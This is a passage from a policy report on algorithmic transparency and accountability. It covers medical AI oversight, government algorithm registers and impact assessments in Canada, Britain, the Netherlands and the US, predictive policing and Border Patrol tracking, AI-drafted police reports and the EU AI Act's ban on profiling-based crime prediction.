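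### What regulators disclose and hospitals check

Most medical AI reaches US hospitals without a trial like MASAI. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. It authorised most of them after finding each one substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The manufacturer usually has to supply test results, but not proof that patients live longer or recover faster.

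The FDA publishes a summary for each AI device it authorises, but these summaries often omit what a hospital would need to judge whether the results apply to its patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Of these, 53% did not state how much data the developer had used for training, and 96% gave no demographic information about the patients. Only six devices had reported data from a randomised trial. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries show, but hospitals cannot use evidence they have not seen to choose between products.

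The FDA's list also leaves out much of the software that hospitals use to predict risk, including Epic's sepsis model. The hospital may be the only independent checker of these tools. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their health records system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias.

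The US health department's analysis of the 2024 survey gives higher figures. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and that 82% of those hospitals checked it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may have counted hospitals differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Neither shows how thorough the checks were. A hospital could have tested the care-management score for both and still missed the problem if it compared the predictions only with costs.

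The care-management score reached "acknowledged", because the vendor confirmed the fault and tested a correction. The sepsis model reached "use changed" at hospitals that adopted the new version, but many organisations kept the old version for at least three years after the new one became available. Hospitals have come closer to meeting the AI Now Institute's demands for testing and monitoring than its demand to stop using black boxes. More hospitals now use predictive models, and most of those that check their models can't see inside them.

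## From 2019: government registers, impact assessments and purchasing rules

In 2018 New York City set out to study its agencies' automated systems but could not get a list of them. Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and the US federal government later told agencies to publish such lists, assess systems before using them, or write conditions into vendor contracts.

### New York: a task force without a list

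In 2017 New York City Council member James Vacca proposed that city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms. The council passed a weaker bill that December, according to InfoQ's *New York Creates Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Making* (2018). Local Law 49 of 2018 created a task force to recommend which systems should face oversight, how people could get an explanation of a decision, how to check whether a system harmed particular groups, and what the city should publish.

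The members included city officials and outsiders, among them Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. They had little power. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) described its recommendations as advisory, and the law did not require agencies to hand over proprietary information or anything that might interfere with police work.

City agencies would not give task force members even a basic list of the systems in use, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), which partly blames a habit of keeping vendors' technology secret. At a thinly attended public forum in April 2019, almost a year after the mayor announced the task force, members confirmed that they still had no list. They were also still arguing about what counted as an automated decision system, according to the Surveillance Technology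 Oversight Project (2019), a New York privacy group.

The city disputed that the task force's members had lacked information. A spokesperson told MuckRock for *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* that the members had reviewed examples from transport, policing, education and emergency management. But the members could not tell from a few examples chosen by the agencies what they had not seen. Whittaker said in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that the city had stonewalled, and that someone could have written the final report without convening a task force. In December 2019 the AI Now Institute published a rival report, *Confronting Black Boxes*, edited by Richardson (2019), with its own recommendations to agencies.

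After the official report came out, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms officer by executive order. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), the order did not guarantee the officer a full list either, and the city had not yet budgeted for the post. Another council member, Peter Koo, proposed that every agency report its systems each year, and the council made this a legal duty in 2022. It took New York more than four years after Vacca's bill to require the list that the task force had needed at the start.

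### Canada: points, levels and duties

Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment for each automated system before they use it to make, or help make, a decision about a person or business. The requirement applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover city police forces or provincial hospitals.

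The assessment is a questionnaire. The May 2026 version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level: I (up to 25%), II (26% to 50%), III (51% to 75%) or IV (76% and above).

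Suppose a department wants a model to approve simple claims for a disability benefit and send the rest to staff. Its invented scores are:

| Risk area | Maximum | Benefit model |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 169 | 91 |

The risk score is 91 out of 169, or 54%, which is Level III. If the department earns 61 safeguard points (79%), it stays there. If it earns 62 (81%), the score falls to 77.35, or 46%, and the model drops to Level II. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out, in its April 2023 text, what depends on that one point:

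| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human makes the final decision | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval before use | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

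With 61 points, a staff member must make the final decision on every claim and the head of the department must approve the model, but with 62 the model can approve or refuse claims by itself. The deduction rewards departments for planning safeguards, but a smaller deduction for each safeguard would avoid such a sharp drop.

Opacity has little effect on the score. The algorithm section, which includes a question on whether the system can explain its outputs, is worth at most 15 points, or 9% of the total. A system that scored the maximum there and nothing elsewhere would be at Level I. Under the instructions, departments that do not know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. On risk questions, a department that cannot find out how a vendor's product works may therefore get a lower risk score than one that knows the product is hard to explain.

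Other parts of the directive limit secrecy more firmly. When a department licenses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it, and to let outside experts test it, for an audit, investigation or court case. Departments must also explain their decisions. At the lowest level a general published explanation is enough, but at higher levels they must give a personal explanation to anyone they refuse. The rule on expert review is looser than it sounds, because the department can pay a specialist firm to do the review.

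The AI Now Institute probably influenced the design. In April 2018, a year before the directive took effect, it published a plan for impact assessments by public agencies. The Canadian government says it consulted universities and civil society groups, and it developed the questionnaire in public. No single scandal or court ruling is an obvious alternative explanation.

### How many assessments Canada published

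Canadian departments had published 22 assessments by 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 at around the same time. Departments have since added more, including an August 2025 assessment for facial recognition in the passport programme, which is listed on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

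The number of missing assessments is hard to determine. A Treasury Board official told Global News that the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The 22 assessments counted in 2024 cannot be compared directly with that total, because the register includes early experiments, which need no assessment. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) also found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of the register's 409 entries were for internal use, which leaves about 57, more than twice the number of assessments. Some of those 57 may be chatbots or other tools that make no decisions about people, while some internal tools may well help staff decide a claim.

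The register could settle the question if each entry linked to an assessment or explained why the system did not need one. Das and colleagues make the related criticism that entries describe what each tool can do but give little information about how much discretion staff have, what training they get or how uncertain the results are. Someone refused a visa could learn that the department uses a model, but not how to challenge the model's output.

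### Britain and the Netherlands: who has to file

Britain introduced a standard form for describing public sector algorithms in November 2021. The form was voluntary at first, and few public bodies filled it in. By May 2025 the government had published 59 records, 53 of them in the previous 12 months, after it had made the form compulsory for central government, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). That leaves about six records from the two and a half years of the voluntary scheme. *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a total of 125 by early 2026, and a later count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives 136.

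The duty covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) gives the example of a score for the risk of harm associated with a detainee. A prison service using such a score would have to file a record. Durham police would not have had to file one for HART, because the rule excludes local police forces.

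Under the policy, departments can withhold what they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, but they should not stretch the exemption for commercial secrets. Their invitations to bid should make clear that vendors must accept this openness. *Designing transparency for government AI* justifies the scheme by citing the 2020 exam results, when an algorithm unfairly favoured private school pupils in England, and welfare scandals abroad. Those scandals probably did more than the early warnings to persuade ministers, though both raised the same concern about secrecy.

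The Dutch Algorithm Register is much larger. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service, and listed 1,424 in March 2026. In response to parliament's repeated complaints about slow progress, ministries promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. According to another letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the finance ministry set a later deadline of 2026 for its benefits office, whose false fraud accusations against thousands of parents had helped bring down the government in 2021.

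| | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to file | Central government departments and many of their agencies | Ministries and their agencies, under promises to parliament |
| Who else files | Some councils, police forces and others | Many municipalities and others |
| Entries | 125 in early 2026 | 1,424 in March 2026 |
| Police | Not required; two police bodies listed | 15 entries |

The totals are not a fair measure of openness. The Dutch register includes payroll software and a tool that blacks out personal details in documents, neither of which Britain would normally require a department to report.

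On policing, though, the Dutch register is ahead. The police had six entries in 2025, by the count in Officiële bekendmakingen, and 15 in spring 2026, including face comparison, fingerprint matching and a tool for searching video footage. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Police* page labels four of the 15 as high-risk AI. The police left the impact assessment field blank for six of the 15, including two of the high-risk entries. Assessments may exist for these six, but a reader cannot tell from the register. One entry, a forecast of the amount of crime in each neighbourhood, is labelled "Out of use", so the register can at least show that a tool is no longer in use.

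The only police forces in Britain's repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, are West Midlands and, in a joint entry, Hampshire and Thames Valley. A 2026 study found that there was no single record of which AI tools British police were using, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*. In June 2026 the government promised a public registry for police in England and Wales, with a first version by the autumn (*PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*). The registry does not seem to have appeared by early December.

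### The United States: an inventory, then two sets of memos

In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, except classified and sensitive ones, and publish the lists. The order was meant to encourage agencies to adopt AI, and it presented transparency as a way to win public trust. Congress wrote the inventories into law two years later.

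Agencies were slow to comply. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University checked compliance with the order, an earlier order and a law on AI. They could confirm compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements, and about half or more of the agencies had not published an inventory. An agency might have done some of the work without publishing it, but the inventories were meant mainly to inform the public.

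The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set stricter terms in March 2024. Its memo M-24-10 required agencies to assess and test any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to check for differences in performance between demographic groups. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, get an extension or waiver, or stop using the system. This came close to the AI Now Institute's original demand, because an agency that could not show its system worked would have to stop using it.

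A second memo, M-24-18, covered purchasing. It required agencies to get enough information from vendors to assess and monitor what they bought, and it applied to invitations to bid issued from late March 2025. In early April 2025 the new Trump administration replaced both memos with M-25-21, on use, and M-25-22, on purchasing. By then M-24-18 had applied for less than two weeks, so it can hardly have changed what agencies bought.

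The replacement memo M-25-21 still requires testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for AI it calls "high-impact", and tells agencies to stop using systems that fall short. It gave them until 3 April 2026 to comply, 16 months after the earlier deadline. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), impact assessments must still cover data about groups that the law protects from discrimination, but the memo dropped the explicit duty to compare performance between demographic groups. A comparison of this kind revealed the fault in the hospital care-management score. M-25-22 tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to stop vendors from training AI on government data without permission.

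### What the Homeland Security inventory reveals

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement and border control, shows that an agency can report the required information about its AI and still leave out a lot. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the department's AI inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the inventory did not give the public enough detail to judge the risks. Both can be right, because the auditors checked whether the information was there, not whether the systems worked.

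The inventory entries for two tools used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), described by EconoTimes, show the problem. One is Mobile Fortify, an app that sends a person's face or fingerprints to matching systems run by the border agency. DHS classes it as high-impact. In the version of the inventory updated in June 2026, two months after the deadline, ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. Asked whether it monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answers that it has set up sufficient procedures. It gives no results or error rate, so someone the app had wrongly identified could not learn from the entry how often it makes such mistakes.

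The second tool, ELITE, extracts addresses from criminal records, warrants and other documents to help officers find people. Under M-25-21, a system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. DHS first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then decided that it was not, on the grounds that officers review each address before deciding what to do. The extra safeguards for high-impact systems therefore don't apply to it.

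Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this reasoning a fallacy. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, but the objection is persuasive. An officer chooses among the addresses the tool supplies, so the review cannot add a better one that the tool missed. The argument from human review could also exempt most police software, including the Border Patrol's programme for flagging vehicles, since an officer usually acts last. Canada's directive closes this gap by covering tools that only assist, and the EU's top court narrowed a similar gap when it ruled on credit scores that banks rely on heavily. However, a rule covering every tool an officer consults would include ordinary search software, and agencies would spend their time assessing trivial systems.

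The public list is also incomplete. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that the department had left 66 AI uses in its internal inventory off the public one without formally justifying the omission, EconoTimes reports. In October 2026, DHS adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). OMB already allowed waivers of individual safeguards, but under the new policy even the department's outright bans depend on one official's judgement.

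### A required audit that few employers published

Measurements of how many organisations publish a required audit are rare, but one exists for New York City's law on hiring software. Since July 2023, city employers that use software to substantially assist or replace a person's judgement in hiring or promotion must have it independently audited for bias each year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

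This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some used no such software, and others could decide that it did not assist them enough to count. As with ELITE, the organisation that had to follow the rule could decide whether it applied. Outsiders could not see how an employer made its decisions, so they could not tell a lawful absence from a violation. A state audit in December 2025 reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

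### Contract clauses and the missing refusals

A contract can secure access to a system before any dispute, so people such as Houston's teachers may not have to sue to check their scores. Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for this purpose around 2020. They separate information that the city may publish, such as a system's purpose and the kinds of data it uses, from technical details such as source code, which an auditor can inspect in confidence. They also require the vendor to help the city explain decisions to the people affected. A group supported by the European Commission adapted the idea into voluntary model clauses for public buyers across the EU, first published in 2023, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

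No public body is known to have refused or changed a purchase because a vendor would not accept such clauses. This is weak evidence that the clauses have no effect, because few buyers publish their negotiations. A vendor that dislikes the terms may not bid, and one that accepts them may quietly improve its documentation. But a clause may also go unused after the contract is signed, particularly if the buyer has no one who could examine the source code. Researchers could investigate whether the clauses have an effect by asking a sample of buyers for the bids, the questions vendors raised about the clauses and any requests to inspect a system after the sale. Even five cases in which a vendor released test results only after a buyer insisted would be better evidence of an effect than another set of model clauses.

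Governments in all these places have reached "rule made". Canada, Britain and the Netherlands have partly reached "rule obeyed", since they have published real assessments and records, though with gaps. US agencies file inventories, but the DHS entries show that a completed form can contain very little. None of these registers, assessments or purchasing rules is known to have made an agency withdraw a system. The label for the Dutch police's neighbourhood forecast records its withdrawal but gives no reason.

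## From 2021: police use of AI after the cancellations

PredPol lost its best-known customer, Los Angeles, in 2020, and within four years the company was closing. Its engineers, patents and customers went to SoundThinking, which still sells crime forecasts to police. Police in the United States and Britain have also adopted other kinds of AI, some harder to inspect than PredPol's software.

### From PredPol to ResourceRouter

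PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. EFF estimates that around 38 cities were using its software at the time. In August 2023, Ralph Clark, the chief executive of SoundThinking, told investors that his company had hired Geolitica's engineering team and was negotiating to buy parts of Geolitica. SoundThinking is best known for ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire. Clark planned to move Geolitica's customers to SoundThinking's own "patrol management" product, according to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023).

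That product, ResourceRouter, grew out of HunchLab, a PredPol rival that SoundThinking bought in 2018. Each day it forecasts where serious crimes such as robbery and burglary are likely across the whole city and suggests where to patrol, according to SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter FAQs*. In Worcester, Massachusetts, it suggested 20 patrol routes on which officers must get out of their cars and walk, according to a police report quoted in *What is ResourceRouter?*, from the local newsletter Worcester Sucks.

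SoundThinking (2024) contrasts ResourceRouter with "traditional predictive policing, which often leads to over-policing". The company thus uses the critics' complaint as a sales argument, although its software still forecasts crime and directs officers to the places where it predicts crime.

Some of the differences could limit the feedback loop. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Proactive Patrol* states that the software limits how long officers patrol an area and how often it sends them back. In the two-district example, such a limit would stop one district from eventually getting every patrol, but it would not by itself divide patrols correctly between the two. Residents also report many burglaries and robberies, which weakens the loop.

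ResourceRouter is harder to understand than PredPol in one respect. PredPol had published its formula, while HunchLab used machine learning, according to slides from a workshop at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. But SoundThinking says it logs the data each model uses, the forecasts it produces, and the time, place and tactics of patrols. If the police or the company released good logs, an auditor could learn more from them than the Los Angeles inspector general learned about PredPol.

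ResourceRouter's customer base more than doubled in 2024, according to SoundThinking (2025), which credits new features and a shortage of police officers. Some of this growth may have come from police forces switching from Geolitica. The increase is also hard to interpret without the starting number, since going from 10 customers to 20 would mean much less than going from 100 to 200.

### What newer evaluations find

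In July 2026 the R Street Institute, a US research group that favours limited government, reviewed the evidence on crime forecasting and recommended that police "adopt with caution". It found the best results for risk terrain modelling, which maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings that tend to attract crime. The method can mark a place as risky before police have recorded any crime there. Evaluations in several cities, including Newark, Kansas City and Colorado Springs, found that action tailored to the mapped risky places reduced crime.

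Risk terrain modelling comes close to the kind of interpretable model Rudin wanted. A resident can see that a street ranks high because of, say, three empty houses and a poorly lit bus stop, and can ask the city to deal with those instead of sending more patrols.

Evidence for less transparent tools is weaker. Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013 and reported that crime fell by 8% and 9% there while it rose in zones without the software. But two zones are a small sample, and if the police chose them because crime was unusually high, it might have fallen anyway. RAND ran a randomised trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime. A 2024 review of place-based forecasting screened 161 studies and found only six randomised field studies that checked whether crime had moved elsewhere.

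R Street concludes that the most transparent approaches also have the best evidence, but this does not establish that transparency made them work. Shreveport's police built their model themselves, so its poor result cannot be blamed on a secretive vendor. Cities that used risk terrain modelling often did more than send patrols, so the extra measures may explain their success. To separate the effect of these measures from the effect of how areas are chosen, researchers could randomly assign whether risk terrain modelling, commercial software or a plain map of past crimes is used to choose the areas, and keep the number of patrols and the other measures the same in each.

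There seems to be no published independent trial of this kind for ResourceRouter. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of the National Academies workshop, reports that the economist Jens Ludwig called for an agency like the FDA to weigh the costs and benefits of police technology. For now, a police force can buy a forecasting product without such evidence.

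### Vehicles flagged by their driving patterns

The US Border Patrol uses an algorithm that looks for suspicious trips, judging each vehicle by its starting point, destination and route. Roadside cameras track these trips by reading number plates. Tau and Burke (2025) gave the first detailed account of how the programme works in an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*.

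The Border Patrol's camera surveillance began about a decade ago and has expanded well beyond the border. The agency hides many cameras in traffic barrels and other road equipment. In 2017 it said it would remove covert cameras after each investigation, but some have become permanent. For a time, it also had access to at least 1,600 license plate readers in 22 states through Flock Safety, a private company.

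When Border Patrol agents find a trip suspicious, they may ask local police to stop the car for a minor offence. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the official reason conceals the tip. In 2022 a Houston man, Alek Schott, drove to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight and went to a business meeting with a colleague. Sheriff's deputies stopped him on the way home at the Border Patrol's request, held him for more than an hour and found nothing. He sued, and his lawyers recovered some of the messages between a deputy and federal agents.

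The programme has been far more secret than PredPol. Tau and Burke could not find out what the algorithm counts as an odd route or a suspiciously quick return. Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), told cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold records from Tau and Burke. Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to keep details of its cameras out of court. Without knowing the criteria, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the software is complex or just applies a few crude rules.

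Its accuracy is equally uncertain. One former agent claimed that 85% of his stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful stop based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

The 85% figure probably does not describe the algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million car trips carry contraband, and that the software flags 80 of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent trips, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. For 85% to be correct, with the same 80 smuggling trips flagged, it could flag only about 14 of the 999,900 innocent trips. The agent was more likely describing the few cars he chose to stop after judging the flags himself. The agency could clarify this by publishing the number of flags,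 stops, searches and finds.

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also examine people's financial activity. One analyst tipped off Montana's highway patrol about Kyle Olson, who was driving through the state. An officer stopped him for an obstructed number plate, and he was later charged with drunk driving and a marijuana offence. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that CBP would not disclose which financial data it monitors or whether it gets warrants.

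Olson learned of the unit because prosecutors had to give his defence a document about the stop, according to Techdirt's *predictive policing*. A driver whom police search and release has no criminal case, so he or she has no such right to see the evidence. The people the system wrongly flags are therefore the least likely to find out about it.

### Whether US courts will restrict the tracking

OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that members of Congress have questioned the programme's legality, but no law has stopped it. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, may not restrict the algorithm itself. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and courts let them base it on many sources, including tips. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, told the National Academies workshop that judges would therefore probably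 treat an algorithm's prediction as one more source.

Challenges to the collection of location data may have a better chance. In October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, described plate readers as indiscriminate mass surveillance, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*. But a California court dismissed a challenge to the San Jose police's warrantless searches of plate records from nearly 500 cameras. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, argue that the decision ignored Supreme Court rulings on tracking people over time, including one only months old. Both work for EFF, which plans to appeal on behalf of the groups that sued.

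If higher courts required a warrant to search stored plate records, the Border Patrol would struggle to justify its method. Police normally get a warrant by explaining why they suspect a particular person or vehicle. The Border Patrol's software scans everyone's trips to find out whom to suspect, so agents could not give that explanation before the search.

### Reports drafted by language models

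Some US police forces now use language models to write reports. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer then edits and signs it. A prosecutor may rely on the report when deciding whether to charge someone, so an error can have serious consequences.

Keeping the first draft matters more here than being able to explain the model. Suppose the software writes that a driver "reached for the glove box", the officer leaves this in, and the video shows the driver reaching for a phone. If the police had kept the draft, a defence lawyer could show that the phrase came from the software and ask whether the officer remembered seeing the driver do this. Otherwise, people would assume that the officer wrote it. Draft One originally did not save its drafts, and EFF considered it unclear whether such products complied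 with laws on keeping public records.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police who use AI to write a report to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final version. Every page of the report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. Police must also record who used the AI and which footage it drew on, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

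Utah passed a disclosure law earlier in 2025 than California, although Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require disclosure. Utah's law requires a disclaimer on AI-written reports and a statement from the officer that they are accurate. It does not require police to keep the first draft, so it gives a defence lawyer much less material for challenging a report than California's law does.

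The California law covers software that drafts a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but not every use of AI, according to Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*. A lawyer can compare a draft with the video but cannot see why the model produced a particular word. No one seems to have published a check of whether police are following the law.

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored SB 524. An analysis by the California State Assembly warned that officers might trust the software too much and review its work less carefully. The bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, pointed to AI "hallucinations", statements that a model makes up. Both concerns are about language models, which police were not using to write reports when the early warnings appeared. But USACM had asked institutions in 2017 to keep records that would allow an audit, and SB 524 makes this a legal requirement.

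### Facial recognition and Britain's plans

Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces. It can return a close match even if the right person is not in the database, so police need other evidence before arresting anyone. Gizmodo describes two recent wrongful arrests in Florida that followed incorrect matches. One man spent 83 days in jail and lost his job, and his family became homeless. Police arrested the other despite evidence that he had been hundreds of miles away at the time of the crime.

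A proper check of the second man's whereabouts would probably have helped him more than an explanation of the software's match. These cases show how badly police can handle a match, but not how often they do. Estimating that would require police to publish the number of searches, resulting arrests and matches that turned out to be wrong.

Britain is expanding its use of the technology. In January 2026 the Home Office announced £140 million over three years for PoliceAI, its programme for AI in policing, according to Computer Weekly. Part of the money is for 40 new live facial recognition units, which use the kind of facial recognition at issue in the Bridges case.

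British police also use prediction tools widely. According to Amnesty International's UK announcement of its 2025 report, *Automated Racism*, at least 33 police forces use them, almost three quarters of the total, including the Metropolitan Police, Greater Manchester and West Midlands. In 2019 the civil liberties group Liberty had found 14 forces that were using, had used or planned to use such tools. The two groups may have defined the tools differently, so the figures do not prove that use more than doubled, but they make it unlikely that the withdrawals in Kent and Durham led to a national decline in use.

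Amnesty argues that the tools lead to racial profiling and break human rights law. Its count of the forces involved doesn't distinguish a force that maps burglaries once a month from one that scores individuals every day. The public registry that the government promised in June 2026 would help distinguish them if it recorded what each tool predicts and what officers do with the result.

Britain has no dedicated law on police AI. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework for facial recognition, but Parliament does not seem to have passed one by early December 2026. Police still rely mainly on their general powers, limited by data protection, equality and human rights law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of those limits by giving police more freedom to make decisions without human involvement, except when they use sensitive data.

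### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling

The EU's AI Act has banned one form of predictive policing since 2 February 2025. Nobody may sell or use an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of the person's character. Profiling here means using software to evaluate personal data, such as where someone lives or how much debt they have.

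The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. It also generally does not cover predictions about places, because they do not assess an individual. According to the Act's introduction, customs officers may use software to predict where drugs or illegal goods are, for example from known smuggling routes.

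These distinctions would affect familiar tools differently if EU police used them:

| Tool | Probable position under the ban |
|---|---|
| PredPol's forecasts of burglary by street | Allowed, because they concern places |
| Chicago's list of people likely to shoot or be shot | Disputed, because past arrests are facts but need not be linked to any current crime |
| The Border Patrol's flagging of cars | Disputed, because travel patterns can be profiling, but the agency could claim that it was looking for smuggled goods |
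| A program that ranks suspects whom witnesses placed at a burglary | Allowed, because the assessment starts from evidence about that crime |

The ban's reach depends largely on how courts interpret the word "solely". A police force could add one relevant fact to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. If courts accepted that argument too easily, the ban would prohibit little. R Street describes the Act as banning systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, which is broader than the text.

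Campaigners clearly influenced this rule. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban predictive policing. Rights groups campaigned for a ban, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted for one that also covered predictions based on location or past criminal behaviour. Negotiations with national governments then narrowed it. The Dutch police's neighbourhood forecast, now marked "Out of use", made predictions about places, so the ban probably does not explain why it was withdrawn.

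No police force is publicly known to have been fined or given an order under the ban. This could mean that police are complying, that nobody has complained or that the authorities have not investigated. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a police force might face a smaller penalty than its supplier, or none.

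Police tools outside the ban, such as systems that assess a person's risk of offending by using more than a profile, may still count as high-risk. Their developers and users will have duties on testing, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and police will have to assess the effect on people's rights. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for these systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

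Even then, only certain authorities will be able to read the part of the EU database where police must register their high-risk systems. A Dutch resident may therefore learn more from the national register, despite its gaps, than from the EU one.

### Whether the withdrawals lasted

There is no sign that Los Angeles, Chicago or Durham has brought back the tools it dropped. More than five years have passed in each case, long enough to count as "change lasted" for those tools. The evidence is weaker for similar products, because police do not always announce what they use. Pittsburgh, for example, tested its forecasting software for well over a year before the public could learn of it.

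The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, is under a stricter restriction. From 2011 it used an algorithm to list people, including children, as likely offenders. Deputies then repeatedly visited them and their families, often at night. Former deputies told journalists they were ordered to pressure people until they moved away or sued. R Street reports that in 2024 the office settled four residents' lawsuit for $105,000, admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights, and agreed never to run a similar programme. A new sheriff would have to comply with that settlement, whereas a new police chief in Los Angeles could reverse the memo that ended PredPol.

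The change did not last in US policing as a whole. The cancellations and bad publicity may have contributed to PredPol's closure, but SoundThinking saw enough demand to take over its customers. Forecasting continued under another name, while the Border Patrol's tracking of drivers grew in secret. More British forces seem to use prediction tools now than when Durham and Kent gave theirs up. California, Utah and the EU have reached "rule made", but little is known so far about whether police obey those rules.

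## 2024 to 2026: US rules on opening health algorithms to inspection

Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health record software in the United States have had to tell hospitals how they built and tested the predictive tools that come with it. The agency that created this requirement has repealed it, effective 28 December 2026. Other rules still apply to hospitals and insurers, but none guarantees hospitals the same information.

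### Which software HTI-1 covered

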